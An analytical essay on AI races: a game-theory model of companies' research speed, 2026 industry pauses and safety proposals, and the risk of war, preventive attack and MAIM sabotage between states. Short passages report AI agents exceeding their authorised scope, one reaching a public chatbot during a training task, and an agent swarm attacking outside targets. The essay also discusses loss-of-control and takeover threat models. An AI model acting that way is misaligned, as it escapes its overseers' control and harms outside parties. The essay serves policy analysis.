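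Gan's most surprising result is that companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule, without anyone forcing them, if they all published their capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and each company's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. Gan admits that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that findings also reach foreign rivals. Publication would also help people who want to use AI for deliberate harm, an effect the model leaves out.

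Restraint by one company achieves much less, because the other two can still cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. If one company alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Most of this improvement comes from the first company's own cut. By Gan's formula, the chance would have fallen to 61% even if its rivals hadn't reacted.

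### Illustrative inputs and cases that do not fit

Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from racing, and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 40% risk under strict regulation, which Gan uses to work out how much safety research helps, comes from the same example. Gan calls the inputs illustrative. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average.

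The importance of the prize is also partly an assumption. Gan supposes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, finds that discounting and the shared danger can't fully explain such haste, and sets κ high enough for the contest to explain the rest. This method attributes to the prize any haste that has other causes, such as impatient investors, fear of a Chinese rival or a belief that the danger is small.

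Of these, a belief that the danger is small could matter most. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, companies would put more than half their computing power into research even without competition, and no value of κ fits the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk run from 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure. Still, a chief executive who agrees with them could race without caring much about coming first.

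The model also fails to fit if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Spreading the same danger over fewer months makes each month of exposure worse, so a company whose rivals devote 50% of their computing power to research does better by either almost stopping or racing at full speed. A takeoff this short is plausible, since the median forecasts Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. If κ keeps its original value, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% to 79%. The model also fails to fit if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having systems in use rather than from training new ones.

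Gan's model makes two simplifications that matter when judging real companies. First, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't pause, watch what its rivals do and start again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, which is why restraint sometimes benefits the leader in their model. Second, Gan's companies get nothing from serving customers during the takeoff. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position can sell some of the computing power it doesn't use for research, so it may lose less by slowing down than Gan assumes.

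### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 much as the mechanism would predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models pass certain thresholds of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

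Later in the year, however, companies did slow down. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a competitive cost (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

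Anthropic followed in November by delaying its next leading model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also began requiring a 14-day wait before each new frontier model can help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

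These pauses suggest that competition leaves AI companies some room for restraint, though accidents may have forced them to stop. That is largely true of OpenAI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, links its pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Such an incident harms the company responsible by bringing bad publicity and attention from regulators. A company that stops to avoid those harms may still ignore dangers that fall mostly on other people.

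Anthropic's delay is better evidence that companies have some freedom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, though incidents may still have played a part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, Amodei (2026) had named OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, as one of two things that convinced him the industry should slow down. But Anthropic was reacting to a danger it had seen mainly at a rival, and no emergency of its own forced it to delay.

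Anthropic may have been unusually able to afford the delay. According to UA.News, it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Some of the work also serves the company's commercial interests. For example, it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder for outsiders to steal.

Six weeks is also too short a delay to contradict the race models. By Gan's formula, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would reduce a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. At the speed where racing companies settle, that loss almost exactly balances the company's gain from a smaller risk of catastrophe, so even a selfish company could pause for six weeks and lose almost nothing overall. But if it alone slowed to the pace of the common rule while its rivals continued at full speed, it would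 lose nearly 30% of its expected payoff.

A better test of competition is what rivals do during a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, says that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, OpenAI's pause didn't stop Google from releasing models. The commentary also quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that close to its rivals might lose its place after one or two more delays of that length.

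The pauses therefore suggest that competition is weaker than the crudest version of the argument assumes, in which no company can stop even for a day. They do not show that any company would stop for a year. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, in defending their proposals for common standards, complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies take comparable care, as one would expect from a company in a race.

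In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, wins recruits because of it and leads its competitors to copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up everyone else.

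Something like a race to the top happened in September, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do so too. But evaluators don't slow a company down much, so a rival can copy the practice without falling behind. A company that copied a delay of several months would fall behind any rivals that didn't. The race to the top is therefore likely to be strongest for the precautions that slow companies down least.

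### Proposals to slow down together

Since restraint by one company hurts that company and achieves little, the main proposals of 2026 called for companies to act together. In June, Anthropic asked for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work, Quartz reported. Anthropic said all the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

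More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to coordinate do not yet exist. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

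People inside AI companies say they feel the pressure described in the models, which is useful evidence about competition. Their statements are weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is, because a company that wants to keep racing can also use its rivals as an excuse.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But by Gan's figures, a shared delay of one year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, assuming a starting chance of 75%.

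Support for the plan was quick but conditional. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold what they developed from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse but does little about the danger from research inside the company. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

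On 29 September the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

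Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because a company that passes every audit still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still make the race less dangerous by leading companies to do more safety research, so Gan tests a case in which all three companies raise safety research's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%. The added safety makes them less afraid of moving fast, so they also raise capability research to 75%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, it would be 4.1%.

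A fall of 21 percentage points would be worth having, so Gan's result is no reason to dismiss audits. The model also leaves out the main way audits could help slow a race, which is by showing companies that their rivals are obeying a speed limit. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. On this view, audits achieve little by themselves, but a later agreement on speed would depend on them. However, the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, which limits what competitors can learn from them.

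Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, goes further than the Accord. He asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI can be used to build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for research on future models, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Unlike an audit, the wait would directly limit the speed of development, and because it would bind every American company, none would fall behind another by complying.

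Critics doubt the motives behind these appeals. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June appeal. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that rules written with the largest companies would keep newcomers out.

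In a race, a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still hurry until it comes, just as a country can build missiles while it negotiates a treaty, so the suspicion of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks. Le Pogam's objection is harder to answer. Gan's common rule is the one that suits the three companies best, and it takes no account of customers who would have to wait years for better medicine or cheaper software. The companies would also be agreeing to hold back, which is the kind of agreement between competitors that competition law exists to prevent. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

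OpenAI's proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay, would make companies prove that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores depend on its internal code. A company could therefore cross a threshold without its rivals knowing. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

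## How competition between states could lead to war over AI

An AI company that falls behind may lose customers and staff, but the law stops it from wrecking a competitor's data centre. States have armed forces, and no court can reliably stop a state from using its own, so a government that fears losing the race can attack its rival.

The most serious case would be a preventive attack on a rival that seemed close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Such an attack could start a war before the technology existed, even if the rival had threatened no one.

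### From a belief about AI to an attack

The path to war begins when a government comes to believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. According to Mateusz, a researcher writing on LessWrong for Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for such a lead. The jump in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it early. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because the leader couldn't dominate a rival that could still strike back. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a "wonder weapon" that might meet these conditions by breaking through cyber defences and disabling an enemy's command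 systems.

The rival must share this belief and expect to suffer if it comes second. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, assumes that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had it, because either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. American promises of good behaviour could do little to calm this fear, because later American governments would inherit the same advantage. Public statements have also given China grounds for this fear. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

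The rival must also see that the leader is getting close and doubt that it can keep up. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, since it would show in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If spies could steal the results, the rival could keep pace without fighting, but the leader would then have gained little from its effort. Security tight enough to stop the spies would give the rival more reason to attack, and it would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it an easier target.

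Finally, the rival must think that an attack would work and would be less bad than waiting. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader's success would lead to the rival's subjugation. It thinks an attack has a 30% chance of preventing that and a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war, which it considers as bad as subjugation. Attacking would then lower the risk of subjugation by 15 percentage points but add 20 points of nuclear risk, so the rival waits. If it came to see a 90% chance of subjugation and a 60% chance that an attack would work, attacking would lower the risk of subjugation by 54 points and still add 20 points of nuclear risk, so it would prefer to attack.

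These beliefs are hard to hold at once. An attack early in a project could do lasting damage, but at that stage the danger looks speculative. By the time the danger is clear, the project may be too well protected or too advanced to stop.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it complete dominance, and feared that an authoritarian state would use it to make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, or because a stronger country defeated them. A government with automated police, an automated army and no serious foreign rival might face neither danger, so losing the race to it could be irreversible.

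Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In his view, a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by pausing to do extra work on alignment, whereas a country only weeks ahead can't pause without risking its lead. The United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more care as its lead grows, which gives this argument some support.

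A government can also have reason to race even if it thinks superintelligence is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad should build the system.

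The weak point in that example is the 20%, which depends on what the United States does. If China would build superintelligence mainly because it feared an American one, American restraint might lower the figure below 10%, which would make holding back the better choice. Mateusz makes a similar point about the whole argument. Even if superintelligence can bring dominance, and American dominance would be good, racing still has to be better than the alternatives once other countries have reacted, because a country can finish ahead of its rival and be worse off than if neither had raced.

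Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would use its lead to improve safety at all. They say the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. They also point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. After that, China would have to accept the American safety regime, or the United States would have to disarm it with acceptable losses.

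### The Manhattan Trap and the triple risk

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they make racing self-defeating. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive and understand what superintelligence could do. If both are true, China would see an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project as a threat to its survival.

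The United States could avoid a serious risk of war if China didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to keep its own project secret, though this is unlikely to work. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but only if the race was very close. This last possibility undermines Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead large enough to give the United States time for safety work may also be large enough to provoke an attack.

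Even if the United States avoided war, it could lose control of the AI system it had built. This would be especially dangerous because the system could defeat every army. The sudden leap that made the country's advantage decisive would also leave little time to test whether methods of control still worked, and a race would draw people and money away from developing them.

Even if the system obeyed its owners, they might be one company, the head of the project or a small part of the security services. They would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Because a race calls for speed and secrecy, legislators and courts would have little chance to set limits beforehand, so the United States could lose its own democracy while beating an authoritarian rival.

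This argument is a strong reply to people who think superintelligence will arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. It is weaker against someone who only wants a strong technology industry, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also do not show that the three dangers together are greater than the danger of a rival's domination. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a government that thought it very unlikely could accept their reasoning and still race.

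In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues listed three dangers of a race: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI. Being overtaken belongs on the list because advocates of racing tend to assume that their side will win. A war would be deliberate harm even if a misjudgement started it, whereas losing control of AI would be an accident.

Preventive attack is only one way a war over AI might start. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can measure AI capability only with imprecise tests. Two states could therefore each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces. An AI race would also raise the stakes in China's dispute over Taiwan's status, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An ordinary crisis that both sides would otherwise have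 settled might therefore become a war over AI.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two dangers, because it could endanger human survival. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Some people reasoned similarly about nuclear war during the Cold War, using the slogan "Better dead than Red".

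### How much trust restraint requires

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines when two countries would choose to hold back. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. It is certain that one of them will develop AGI first. That country receives a benefit A, and the other a smaller benefit B when the technology spreads.

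If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both suffer a loss c if either accelerates, where c covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains 0.5 − x in its chance of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that gain is greater than the cost:

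(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the cost is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to hold back if the other does. The table gives a hypothetical example with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
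| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With the lower cost, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. With the higher cost, it is stable for both to hold back, but also for both to accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating too and only 10 by holding back.

This last result depends on the assumption that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already racing can join in without adding to the danger, so the danger doesn't affect its decision, much as the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect the choice in Tan's model. If the second country's racing increased the harm by more than 20 in this example, that country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits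 of their model.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts countries in a "trust dilemma", the same kind of game as the coordination game above. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even far-from-perfect inspections could make cooperation possible. But in the RAND example with c at 30, a country needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. The quality of inspections needed therefore depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

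Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which countries keep investing over many rounds and AGI might arrive in any of them. Suppose each country commits to one pace until it does. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is what each country earns in a round without AGI if both are cautious, and F is what a lone accelerator earns. With c at 10 in the example above, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution has to pay only about 1.1 more than acceleration in the meantime. If the chance is 50%, caution has to pay 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and it may be hard from the start, because the faster developer will often have the better products to sell. A threat to answer acceleration with permanent acceleration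 can help, but only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also models the race between the United States and China and finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. That fits the effect of a larger c, provided that both governments recognise the danger.

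### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Countries in the RAND game can choose only how fast to develop AI, so they cannot launch a preventive attack. Whether they would want to depends largely on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. An attacker would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

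To destroy them, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation that nobody could test. If this took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, everything would go right only 37% of the time. The numbers are only an illustration, and a real plan could survive some minor failures. Fearon mainly argues that the attacker couldn't reliably estimate its chances. The defender could lower those chances by adding decoys or by moving submarines to a lake such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea.

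A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either. A threatened state could send nuclear weapons by underwater drone, or smuggle them into the enemy's cities in advance. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A cyberattack might temporarily disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, but states can isolate those systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

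Fearon uses North Korea to show that wealth and conventional strength are of little use against a nuclear power. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival, though it might seize disputed territory that the rival didn't consider vital.

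If Fearon is right, coming second in AI would set a great power back but not end its independence, so states would have much less reason to race or attack. According to a commentary for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, the winner of the race won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins.

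Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he can't rule out every imaginable AI capability, such as control over people's minds. But he argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

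Fearon's argument that deterrence would survive is more convincing if AI improves over years than if it leaps ahead suddenly, because the countermeasures he describes take time to build. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so his argument doesn't address the danger of losing control of AI.

### When a preventive attack is likely

A government may attack because it wrongly believes that its deterrent is about to fail. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, warns that a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

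*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack. Their estimate of the danger is among the lowest in this debate, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's is among the highest. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the paper that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. It warns that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but may also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

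Uncertainty about AGI can increase or reduce the pressure on leaders to act early, according to RAND's summary of the research. A leader who can't rule out the worst outcome may not want to wait, but leaders also hesitate to take great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a preventive attack will happen. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. That could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Governments have risked nuclear war when they thought the balance of power was at stake, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

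States are less likely to go to war over AI if they don't believe the loser of the race will be subjugated, but that disbelief is also fragile. Rendall and colleagues report that by September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan falls well short of saying that the loser will be subjugated, but it makes that belief easier for others to adopt.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly fought the leader directly. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players weren't risking real cities. It does show that attacking seems natural to people who accept that the leader would gain a decisive advantage.

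Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Transparency would reassure a state that wrongly feared it was far behind, but a state that was really losing might learn that it had little time left to attack. A faster race would leave less time for the safety work that lowers the risk of an accident.

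### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose preventing a race through a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly interfering with its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping dangerous capabilities and advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

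If the threat worked, a sprint would bring little advantage. In the RAND example with c at 10, raising the slower country's chance of coming first from 25% to 40% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Sabotage that held back the faster country could have that effect. But it would also make war more likely, which would make racing worse for both countries if deterrence failed.

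The name recalls mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear threat deters because retaliation would be terrible, even though it would come too late to prevent the first attack. Sabotage has to come in time to stop the project or delay it long enough to matter.

Critics of the MAIM proposal have questioned whether a state could detect a dangerous project, where it would draw the line and whether sabotage would succeed. They include David Abecassis in *Refining MAIM*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr in a commentary, all writing in 2025.

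Satellites can see a huge new data centre, but not a discovery that lets existing chips do far more. If AI systems were doing much of the research, a project might go from ordinary to dangerous before foreign spies understood what had changed.

Even with good intelligence, it is hard for states to decide what level of AI capability in a rival should trigger an attack. Capability rises by degrees and experts disagree about what tests of it mean, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. If rivals set the threshold early, they would be threatening to attack commercial research that earns money and may cure diseases, but if they set it late, they might have no time left to act.

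Even a strike that destroyed a project's machines may only delay it, because the developers could have copies of the model elsewhere and the researchers would still know how to build another. The threat of strikes also gives every state a reason to hide and protect its projects. Mueller recommends concealment, stronger defences and resilience as ways to discourage attacks on AI development. Each of these would make MAIM less credible, because MAIM requires projects to remain visible and vulnerable.

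A scheme of covert sabotage meant to prevent war could also give a government a mistaken reason to start one. Large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a bug.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack whoever comes first. Secure nuclear forces also reduce the incentive to attack, and unlike MAIM they don't depend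 on a state knowing how close its rival is to superintelligence.

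## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether they could slow down

People who speak of an "AI race" between the United States and China may mean that the two countries' companies are competing over products and chips, that their armed forces are competing over military AI, or that both countries are trying to build superintelligence first. There is plenty of evidence of commercial and military competition, but much less that both countries are racing to superintelligence. Arguments about whether the United States should race to superintelligence usually assume that China is racing too, and the case for an American crash programme depends on that assumption.

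### Products and chips

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Under the plan, the United States would win by loosening regulation, building data centres faster and selling American chips and models to friendly countries. China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for the uptake of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

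Both governments also recruit partners. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains and depend less on China. It counts 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. The editorial compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but some of its own facts weaken the comparison. Pax Silica is not binding, Kazakhstan is involved in both groups, and Singapore wants to work with both American and Chinese AI.

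American chip policy has been less consistent than the slogans about winning. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States had eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. The United States kept strict controls on the best chips and on the machines that make them. China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

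On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. That week, Trump also suggested that Nvidia could sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

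Trump's cabinet disagrees about selling chips to China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured sales, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is more hawkish. Trump said he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

If the United States government were sure that superintelligence would arrive within a few years and determine who ruled the world, it would hardly plan to sell China powerful chips. American chip policy therefore looks more like an attempt to keep a commercial and military lead while allowing some trade than part of an all-out race. It could also reflect an unresolved disagreement within the cabinet.

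### Military AI

The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI that helps them act faster than an enemy. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

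The competition between the United States and China doesn't depend on either country believing in superintelligence. A drone that finds its target a few seconds sooner is worth having even if AI never gets much better. Companies and armies also use many of the same chips and models, so each government can easily see the other's commercial progress as a military threat.

### Whether either government is racing to superintelligence

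In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official American call for such a race. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. AGI falls short of superintelligence, but a country might get from one to the other quickly. However, the commission can only make recommendations, and American companies still do most of the work on frontier AI.

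Trump's statements are harder to interpret. In September 2026 he insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, and in November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI in general, so a promise to win the "SI race" may only be a promise to have the best AI industry. It does not show that the government has decided to build something far more capable than humans.

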